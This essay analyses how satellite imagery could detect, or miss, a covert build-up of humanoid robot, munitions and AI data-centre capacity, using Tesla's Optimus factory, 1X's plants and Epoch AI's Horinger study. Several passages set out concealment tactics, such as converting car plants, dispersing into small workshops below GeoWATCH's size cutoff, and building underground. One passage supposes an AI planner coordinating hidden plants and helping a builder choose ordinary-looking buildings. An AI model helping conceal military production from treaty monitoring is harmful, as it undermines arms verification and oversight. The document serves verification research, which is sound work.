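Tesla's Optimus robot factory in Texas shows how quickly a very large plant can go up and how visible the work is. Tesla North's *Tesla Begins Building Massive Optimus Robot Factory at Giga Texas* (2025) says that Joe Tegtmeyer, who regularly films the site from a drone, reported in November 2025 that construction was starting. Zhou's *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (2026) puts the start of actual building at the end of March 2026, when the ground had just been cleared. Teslarati reports that the first steel was standing by May 27. By September 20, most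 of the main frame was up and crews were pouring concrete on several floors.

The finished building could be more than 4,000 feet (1.2 km) long, or over 120 pixels in a Sentinel-2 image. In clear weather, satellites with free imagery would have recorded the land clearing within a week or two. Analysts would probably notice a secret building of that size within months, since very few buildings are over a kilometre long. They could watch the frame rise and measure the roof, but would have to estimate the number of floors.

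Analysts who spotted a new factory might still not know what it was for. The purpose of Tesla's Texas building is public because the company told its shareholders. Without that announcement, it would look much like a car or battery factory. A government could claim that its robot or munitions factory was one of these, and satellite images might not disprove this for years.

Search software could also miss the largest sites. GeoWATCH discards candidates larger than 8 square kilometres, so it might reject a single zone big enough to make 100 million robots a year, although a person looking at the same images would almost certainly notice it.

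A builder could avoid attracting attention by putting up smaller factories in existing industrial parks. Each would still appear in satellite images, but among tens of thousands of other new sheds. Analysts could know about every building and still not notice that they belonged to the same programme.

### Growth at known plants

A new hall could be publicly reported almost immediately if analysts check the plant every few weeks, but it could go unreported for well over a year if they seldom look, as happened at al-Duwadimi. Images would show new roofs, but a plant could also increase its output a great deal under its existing ones.

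Tesla was making several hundred Optimus robots a week in September 2026, according to *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). At 500 a week, that is 26,000 a year. Tesla's first production lines for the robot are at its existing factory in Fremont, California, where AutoSpies reports a target of a million a year. Reaching that target would increase output nearly 40-fold, perhaps with little change outside except more lorries. Satellites also couldn't detect the obstacles Lambert describes, such as hands that break and suppliers that can't keep up.

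1X aims for a similar expansion on a smaller scale, from 10,000 robots a year to more than 100,000 by the end of 2027, mostly through automation and one more factory. An analyst who estimated output from floor area would miss most of that growth.

Munitions production is harder to expand unnoticed. A plant can machine more shell cases inside an ordinary building, but it still has to fill them with explosive. Extra capacity for making explosives or casting rocket motors usually requires more isolated buildings surrounded by earth banks, which analysts have known how to recognise since the 1960s. Analysts might well detect a fast build-up at the explosives plants before they detected it at the assembly plants, but they could not tell from the explosives plants whether the explosive was going into shells, missiles or drones.

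### Converted buildings

AI 2027 assumes that the build-up begins with converted factories, as in the Second World War. Converting factories would be quicker than building new ones, at least in the West, and much harder to see. Ford converted its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months, according to Denain and Rivière. The plant has about 3 million square feet (280,000 square metres) of floor. At the output per square metre assumed for RoboFab, a factory that size could make about 270,000 humanoids a year.

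China makes about 30 million vehicles a year. By the same rules of thumb, a tenth of its car factory floor could hold enough production lines for about 2.7 million humanoid robots a year. Many Chinese car plants run well below capacity, so the government could convert some of them without creating an obvious shortage of cars.

Satellite images of a car plant being converted to make robots or munitions might show skips, stacked machinery and extra lorries for a few months, but the roof and walls could stay unchanged. The best clue would probably be the finished cars that such plants usually park outside in large numbers. If those disappeared while lorries kept arriving, the plant must be making something else or storing its cars elsewhere. Analysts who were watching would see the change within days, but they would have no particular reason to watch a car plant.

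Satellite images might never reveal what the new product is. Analysts would learn more from car sales, orders for machine tools and reducers, or job advertisements, though a determined government could restrict some of that information too.

### Small workshops and tunnels

Small drones are the easiest weapons to build without being seen. By the earlier workshop estimate, making 100 million FPV drones a year would take about 6,700 workshops of 200 square metres each. Together they would cover only 1.3 square kilometres, and they could use existing buildings. Denain and Rivière note that production of these drones started in workshops, without traditional factories, and grew to more than 2 million a year. Analysts would see almost nothing in satellite images unless they already knew the addresses.

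Making humanoid robots takes more equipment, but 1X's Hayward plant suggests that it doesn't take huge buildings. The plant has a floor area of 5,400 square metres. GeoWATCH's minimum is 7,200, so it would probably ignore a new single-storey building of that size. If each such plant really could make 10,000 robots a year, 100 plants could make a million a year. The plants would look like other light-industrial buildings, and 1X says it set up the Hayward one in three months.

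Spreading production out has drawbacks, as it does for Ukraine's drone makers, but an AI planner might be good at coordinating 100 small plants, which would make dispersal more attractive than it is today. However, thousands of people would know about the plants, at least until robots replaced them, and any of those people could reveal the secret.

Building underground would be far slower. At RoboFab's output per square metre, making a million robots a year would take about 1.1 square kilometres of floor. Digging out that much space would produce about 1.1 million truckloads of spoil, by the earlier calculation. China's 816 plant had about a tenth as much floor, and soldiers worked on it for 17 years without finishing.

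Robots might dig much faster than soldiers did, but they would still have to put the excavated rock and soil somewhere. Analysts could see tunnel entrances and piles of this material within weeks at a site they were watching, or after nearly a year at a site like Behjatabad. They would probably suspect a missile base or nuclear plant first. A small underground plant for the most sensitive parts is plausible, but excavating space for whole factories would make it very hard to double capacity every year.

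### The Huawei data centre at Horinger

The best evidence that large AI projects are hard to hide comes from data centres. Epoch AI's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) examines a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. It uses high-resolution pictures to estimate each building's power from its cooling equipment.

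The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings, but Cottier and Bye could tell the AI buildings apart by their cooling. The buildings in the northern zone had far fewer cooling towers, so the researchers concluded that they were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. In the other two zones, the researchers found four apparently complete buildings with enough cooling for 286 MW of computing equipment.

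The researchers also saw signs of activity. One picture showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, some of the fans had coloured ghost images around them. Satellites often record each colour a fraction of a second apart, so a turning blade appears in a slightly different place in each. The ghost images therefore suggested that the fans were running, and the researchers judged that three of the four buildings were in use.

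To estimate computing capacity from power, Cottier and Bye needed data on Huawei's chip sales and had to assume that chips go into service four months after they are sold. They estimated that the three working buildings had as much capacity as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times the capacity of their central estimate.

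Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* is good evidence that outsiders can measure a Chinese data centre without the owner's help, but Huawei was not hiding this one. The study dates the first land clearing to October 8, 2023, after an official ceremony. The first building was in use by June 2025, 20 months later. Epoch also took important details from public documents. It used a local government notice to help estimate when the fourth building would open, and it lowered its power figures based on a reported occupancy rate of about 76%.

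The search for other Chinese sites is less complete. Cottier and Bye searched the country's main data-centre hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. But Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) note in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity differ 15-fold. They themselves count over 24 GW, based on more than 1,000 facilities. Estimates vary this much even though the industry mostly operates in the open, in buildings that often have recognisable equipment outside.

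AI 2027, by contrast, says that both countries could "easily" hide data centres that broke a treaty. It offers no evidence, and it predicts that other AI systems will later find the hidden sites. The claim seems too strong for a campus like Horinger, which needs hundreds of megawatts and rows of cooling towers. It is more plausible for a smaller data centre inside an existing factory that already has a large power supply. The scenario's robot factories are not secret, since Wall Street invests trillions of dollars in them.

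Robot factories would be harder to identify than data centres but easier to split across several sites. A data centre with more chips has more cooling equipment on its roof, but a robot factory has nothing on its roof that increases with the number of robots. An analyst could therefore learn little about a robot factory from Cottier and Bye's method, even with equally good pictures.

### How long could the growth continue out of sight?

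A programme that kept doubling its output would eventually run out of existing buildings. Suppose China secretly began making a million humanoids a year in converted car plants. If output doubled every year, the programme would need a tenth of the country's car factory floor space after about 17 months and all of it after less than five years. If output doubled every three months, it would need a tenth after about four months and all of it after 14. People would notice a shortage of new cars long before the last plant was converted. After that, the government would have to build new factories, raise output from the same floor space or slow down.

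The factories would also need power. Binder expects that an automated economy without fossil fuels would rely on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants. American power stations generate about 4,300 terawatt-hours a year. If a solar farm yields about 90 gigawatt-hours a year per square kilometre, doubling that supply with solar alone would take nearly 50,000 square kilometres of new farms. That is more than 400 times the floor area needed to make 100 million robots a year at RoboFab's density. Coal or nuclear plants would need much less land, but they are large and easy to recognise.

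New power stations would show that industry was growing unusually fast, but they would not prove that a country was building robots for war. The government could say that they were for homes or data centres. A smaller programme that stopped at a few million robots might never need new power stations, so it would have a better chance of staying secret than an industrial explosion.

AI could also shorten the search. In the earlier example, people needed about 5,000 hours to look once at 30,000 new building sites in a large country. An AI system capable of planning factories could probably do that work quickly and cheaply, and compare the images with trade records and company filings. This might cut delays caused by a shortage of analysts from months to days. But the same system could help a builder choose ordinary-looking buildings and spread deliveries among them. More computing also would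 not let an analyst see through a factory roof.
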